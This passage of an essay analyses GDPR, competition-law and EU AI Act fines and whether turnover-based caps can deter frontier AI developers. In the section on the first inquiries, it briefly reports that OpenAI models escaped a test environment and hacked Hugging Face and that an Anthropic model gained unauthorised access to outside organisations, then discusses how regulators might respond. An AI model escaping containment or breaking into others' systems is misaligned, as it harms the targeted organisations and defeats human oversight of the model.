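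This use of the cap also makes the Court of Justice's warning in *Musique Diffusion française* against giving total turnover too much weight more important. The Regional Court of Bonn objected to an earlier German model on similar grounds in November 2020, when it cut a fine on the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022) reports that the German model was fiercely criticised in court for relying so strongly on worldwide turnover.

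The EDPB defends the use of turnover on the grounds that it indicates a company's size and economic power, and that an authority must still look at each case as a whole. There is also no obvious alternative, because many breaches, such as answering customers' requests months late, produce no sales, and the company's savings from them are hard to estimate. But turnover has no fixed relation to the gain from an offence. In another of the EDPB's examples, a credit agency with a turnover of €35 million charges people for access to their own data. The authority raises its fine from €100,000 to €130,000 to offset the profit, without adjusting for the chance of detection.

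### Groups of companies and the need for fault

The GDPR's articles do not define "undertaking", but recital 150 in the preamble refers to its meaning in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty. Recitals are not binding by themselves, so companies could dispute whether a parent's turnover counted until the Court of Justice ruled.

The first ruling came on 5 December 2023 in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21). The Berlin data protection authority had fined the property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. The Court held that the cap depends on the worldwide turnover of the whole undertaking, as in competition law. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the Court also held that the GDPR alone sets the conditions for liability. German law therefore could not require the authority to attribute the offence to a particular manager before fining the company.

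The companies won on another point. Article 83(2) lists intent or negligence among the factors that an authority must consider, and several authorities had treated it as relevant only to the amount. The Court held that authorities can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement, which brought the GDPR into line with Regulation 1/2003. The standard is not hard to meet, since a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR.

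*ILVA* (C-383/23), decided on 13 February 2025, concerned a Danish furniture chain owned by the Lars Larsen Group. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the breaches involved 350,000 customers. The prosecutor sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000) based on the group's turnover, but the lower court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice confirmed that the group's turnover determines the cap. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* adds that a court must also consider the undertaking when it assesses the recipient's real economic capacity to set the actual fine. That supports the EDPB's use of turnover at the start of the calculation but does not require any particular share.

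Whether these rulings carry over to the AI Act is uncertain. Article 99 refers to an "undertaking", but the Act neither defines the word nor has a counterpart to the GDPR's recital 150. Article 99(7) lists fault as one factor among many, as Article 83(2) of the GDPR does, so the Court could again make it a condition for a fine. However, Article 101, on general-purpose AI models, expressly requires intent or negligence, and an authority could argue that lawmakers deliberately left this requirement out of Article 99.

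### Amazon's €746 million

The fault requirement has already led a court to annul one of the largest GDPR fines. In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million, about 0.2% of its turnover, for the way it used personal data to target advertising. A first court upheld the decision in 2025, but the Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026.

According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, the court still confirmed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis for the processing, had informed users inadequately and had breached their rights of access, correction and erasure. It set aside only the finding on the right to object, because the CNPD had first raised that charge in its final decision.

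The fine was overturned for two other reasons. First, the CNPD had never examined whether Amazon was at least negligent, as it admitted at a hearing in January 2026. *Deutsche Wohnen* applied even though it came more than two years after the CNPD's decision, because the Court of Justice's rulings clarify what a law has meant since it took effect. Second, the CNPD had treated a fine as automatic once it found a violation, without considering a reprimand or an order to comply. The Court of Justice had rejected that approach in a 2024 case about a savings bank. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs not always required to fine for GDPR breaches* (2024) reports that an authority may refrain from acting if the company has already taken the necessary measures.

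The court sent the case back to the CNPD, which may fine Amazon again if it finds negligence and considers a fine proportionate. Other fines from before December 2023 could also be overturned if the authority skipped the same steps, but authorities can avoid the problem in newer decisions by adding a few pages of reasoning. The case still lowers the expected fine for a company weighing its risks in advance, because p in Becker's condition has to include the chance that a fine survives on appeal.

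### The record so far

The law firm DLA Piper, which counts GDPR fines every year, put the total at about €7.1 billion by January 2026. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, accounted for €4.04 billion of that. The total includes all fines imposed, whether or not they have been paid, and the annulment of Amazon's fine has since reduced it by about a tenth.

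The largest single GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. That was about 1.1% of Meta's turnover in the previous year, or roughly 27% of the cap. The Irish authority had not wanted to impose a fine, but the EDPB overruled it and told it to set a starting amount between 20% and 100% of the cap, the range for highly serious infringements. The final fine was near the bottom of that range.

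There is little evidence that the fines changed what companies do. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, use of these vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU, but by the end of the year it had returned to its earlier level. No authority had yet imposed a large fine, so the study measures the effect of the threat of fines. Vendor use may have recovered because that threat faded, or because websites found lawful ways to work with the same vendors.

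Amazon changed its conduct, but the fine was at most one of several pressures on it. By January 2026 it was asking users for consent to targeted advertising, and the CNPD accepted that it complied. It had paid none of the fine by then, and in 2021 a judge had suspended the order to change its practices. The Court of Justice had also ruled against Meta on a similar question, and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, had introduced its own consent rules.

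The table compares the rules for the most serious infringements under each regime, with Article 101 of the AI Act in its own column.

| | Competition law | GDPR | AI Act, Article 99 | AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose AI models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10% of turnover | 4%; 2% for organisational duties | 7% for prohibited practices; 3% for most other duties; 1% for false information | 3% |
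| Fixed sum | None | €20 million or €10 million, if higher | €35 million, €15 million or €7.5 million, if higher; if lower for SMEs and, except for prohibited practices, small mid-caps | €15 million, if higher |
| Whose turnover | The undertaking's, including a liable parent | The undertaking's, as in competition law | The undertaking's, a term the Act does not define | The provider's |
| Intent or negligence | Required | Required since *Deutsche Wohnen* | Listed as a factor | Required |
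| Enforcer | Commission and national competition authorities | National data protection authorities | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | Commission, through the AI Office |

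## Whether turnover fines can discipline frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act treats these models as posing systemic risk and requires their providers to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so.

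### The 3% cap for models

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike Article 99, Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that releases a general-purpose model therefore risks a fine of up to 1.5 times its annual sales.

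The same cap applies if a provider withholds information, gives misleading answers, denies the Commission access to a model or disobeys an order. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for refused information and refused access at 1% or €7.5 million, but those are Article 99's figures for false information. The difference matters because if the maximum fine for refusing access were a third of that for failing a safety evaluation, a developer with something to hide would do better to refuse.

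Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention an undertaking, so it is unclear whether a parent's turnover counts. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For the Gemini models, this suggests that the provider is Google rather than its research lab, Google DeepMind. Google earns nearly all of its parent Alphabet's revenue, so including Alphabet's turnover would barely change the cap, provided that the sales of Google's own subsidiaries count. It would matter more for a group that placed its models on the market through a small subsidiary. If the subsidiary had €2 billion in turnover and the group had €300 billion, the cap would be €60 million based on the subsidiary's turnover or €9 billion based on the group's.

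The wording favours the narrow reading. Lawmakers used "undertaking" in Article 99, and in July 2026 they added "the same undertaking" to Article 75 but left Article 101 unchanged. However, Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and a cap is not dissuasive if a company can lower it by reorganising. The Court of Justice has applied competition law's concept of an undertaking to GDPR fines, but there it could rely on recital 150 of the GDPR.

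### When the 7% tier and daily payments apply

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in the same undertaking. It also supervises systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For systems built on the developer's own model, there are exceptions for certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions.

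The AI Act's 7% turnover cap, in Article 99, applies only to prohibited practices. A chatbot that manipulates users in a prohibited way could trigger it, but a failure to assess the risks of the model itself falls under the 3% cap in Article 101.

Periodic penalty payments have a similar gap. Article 75c, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, allows daily payments to make a company submit to an inspection, answer a formal request or obey a decision about one of these systems. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing but doesn't grant a power to impose them or set a rate. A developer that refuses an inspection of its chatbot can therefore owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, while one that refuses access to its model risks a single fine. After about 219 days, the daily payments could exceed 3% of annual turnover.

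### The procedure and the first requests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand any level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to source code and model weights (the numbers a model learned in training). It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

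Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then see the file, though normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

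The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The earlier date is probably more reliable, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

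In October a second inquiry became public. During the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

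The companies have a serious defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. The exemption's wording also does not fit a model that was already on sale in the EU at the time. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol.

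Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's breach became public in July and Article 101 has applied only since 2 August. The Commission may have to show that the underlying failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued after that date.

### Last year's turnover and this year's stakes

Turnover-based fines can discipline developers only if turnover reflects what is at stake for the company. The table gives the caps for three developers, calculated from 2025 revenue at that year's average exchange rate of about $1.13 to the euro. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports in early 2026.

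| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover in 2025 | $403 billion | about $13.1 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| In euros | €356 billion | €11.6 billion | €4.0 billion |
| Cap (3%) | €10.7 billion | about €350 million | about €120 million |

Alphabet's cap is about 13% of its 2025 capital spending of $91 billion, most of which went on servers and data centres. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. At an average of $120 billion a year, it would spend the equivalent of its cap in just over a day. Anthropic said in a court filing in March 2026 that it had spent over $10 billion on training and running its models, more than 70 times its cap.

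The cap also lags behind growth. It is 3% of revenue in the reference year, which is only 1.5% of current revenue for a company that has since doubled its sales and 0.3% for one that has increased them tenfold. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, and a fine at that time could not have exceeded 0.45% of that amount.

However, slow proceedings can reverse this effect. If the reference year is the one before the decision, as in competition law, the cap rises as the developer grows during the investigation. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €4 billion in the year it breaks the rules and €40 billion in the year before the Commission fines it. The cap is then €1.2 billion, or 30% of turnover in the year of the breach, instead of €120 million. The lag therefore mainly weakens quick fines, which is unfortunate in an industry where a model may be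 obsolete within a year.

A company with investors but few customers is harder to discipline with turnover fines. If it has €50 million in turnover and €2 billion in funding, its maximum fine is €15 million, less than 1% of its funding. If it has not yet placed a model on the EU market, it is not a provider and cannot be fined as one.

### Finding breaches with 36 people

Customers can't see when a developer skips a safety test. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan, roughly one for each company that received the first requests. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendment gave the office AI systems to supervise as well as models.

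The access powers compensate for some of this. A small team that can inspect a model as its developers do may learn more than a large one that relies on documents. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts, and it has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Whistleblowers may be more useful here than in most industries because frontier developers employ many people who worry about safety.

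According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has so far preferred to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents became public because the developers disclosed them. If disclosure leads to a fine, the next developer has a reason not to disclose. The AI Act has no equivalent of competition law's immunity for the first cartel member to come forward. It does require providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so failing to report can be a separate infringement. This duty discourages concealment only if the AI Office can learn of incidents in some other way.

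### The size of recent fines

The Commission's recent fines on technology companies have mostly been far below the cap. In April 2025 it imposed its first two fines under the Digital Markets Act, which has a 10% cap. Apple's €500 million fine, for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers, was about 0.14% of its turnover. Meta's €200 million fine, for its "consent or pay" advertising model, was about 0.13%. Both were less than a seventieth of the maximum. If the Commission fined OpenAI the same share of its cap, OpenAI would pay about €5 million. At 44% of the cap, Google's share in the Android case before appeal, OpenAI would pay about €150 million.

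The social network X may be an exception. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content, transparency and risk management on online platforms and caps fines at 6% of turnover. X does not publish its accounts, but outside estimates put its annual revenue at around $2.5 billion. On those estimates, the fine was more than 5% of X's own turnover, but a much smaller share of the turnover of the wider group around its owner, Elon Musk. The Commission had opened proceedings two years earlier.

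Most frontier developers are American, and the US government has treated these fines as attacks on American companies. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner held up the Google advertising fine for several days during tariff negotiations. The Commission then imposed it, and President Trump threatened new tariffs in response. After the X decision, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The Commission has kept issuing fines under this pressure, but outsiders cannot know how much larger the fines would have been without it.

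Small fines can still work when they come with an order. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025, and Meta agreed that December to let Europeans choose less personalised advertising. Both faced periodic penalty payments if they did not comply. For Meta, these could have reached about €21 million a day, exceeding the original fine within ten days. Article 101 of the AI Act does not let the Commission impose such payments on providers of general-purpose AI models.

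### Whether a developer would feel the fine

A fine at the 3% cap costs any company with annual turnover above €500 million about 11 days of sales. With a 20% chance of such a fine, the expected cost is about two days of sales. A developer that expects to lose more than that by releasing a model a month after its rivals has a financial reason to skip the test that would cause the delay.

Investors can also absorb the cost. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026, more than 200 times the estimated cap on its fine. Investors who accept years of losses in the hope of a dominant position are unlikely to withdraw over a fine of that size. Nor would the fine reduce their dividends, since a company that makes no profit has none to pay.

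An infringement decision may cost a developer more than the fine itself. Banks, hospitals and governments buy these models, and a formal decision that a provider neglected security gives them a reason to buy from someone else. It could also serve as evidence in a damages claim. Listed companies must tell shareholders about material legal proceedings, and Maes found that fines explained only part of the fall in share prices after cartel decisions. It is uncertain how far that result applies to AI developers. Alphabet's share price depends on much besides its models, and customers may keep using the best model on the market despite a regulator's decision.

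### Catastrophes and skipped precautions

No fine can match the harm from a catastrophe. If a model helped someone cause €100 billion in damage, the maximum fine for OpenAI would equal about 0.35% of that. Raising the cap would soon lead to fines the developer could not pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. After a sufficiently bad disaster, there might also be no functioning authority to collect the money.

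This weakens the case for fines less than it seems to, because the Commission can fine a developer for failing to evaluate a model or secure its weights even if no harm has occurred. The fine then only has to outweigh what the developer saved by skipping the precaution. Suppose an outside security test costs €10 million, and the AI Office has a 20% chance of catching and punishing a developer that skips it. By Becker's condition, any fine above €50 million deters, and €50 million is below the cap for all three companies in the table.

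If the test also delays a release by two months, and each month is worth €200 million to the developer, skipping the test saves €410 million. The fine would then have to exceed €2.05 billion to deter the developer, which is possible for Alphabet but almost six times OpenAI's cap. Turnover fines can therefore enforce cheap precautions much more easily than they can make a developer hold back a valuable model, which may be the most important precaution.

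The Commission must also be able to say which precautions the law required. Vague duties risk overdeterrence, for example if developers keep harmless models out of Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, reduces this uncertainty by describing ways to comply. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

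### Fixed-sum penalties

American laws mostly set penalties as fixed sums. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2025, OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 40 minutes on average. The law relies more on publicity and whistleblower protection than on the size of the penalty.

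A fixed fine can become large if it accrues daily. Mills describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 that would impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, which is two-thirds of Anthropic's cap under Article 101 but only about 0.02% of Alphabet's turnover.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

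Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk or, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this procedure to the one in competition law.

Such an order can cost far more than a fine. If a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing all its models from that market costs it as much revenue in 55 days as the largest possible fine. The loss also grows with current sales, without a lag. An order can stop the dangerous conduct in Europe, but it cannot stop the developer from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

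The threat of an order also has a credibility problem, because withdrawing a model would hurt the European businesses that have built products on it. A developer that disobeys an order again faces a fine of at most 3% of turnover. If 20% of its sales are in the EU, it might find paying that fine once cheaper than leaving the market for a year, although the Commission could presumably issue a new order and fine it again. If the developer sells its own chatbot, the AI Office may also be able to act against that system under Article 75c and impose daily payments.

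Italy's data protection authority has used both a processing ban and a fine against OpenAI. In March 2023 it temporarily blocked ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.
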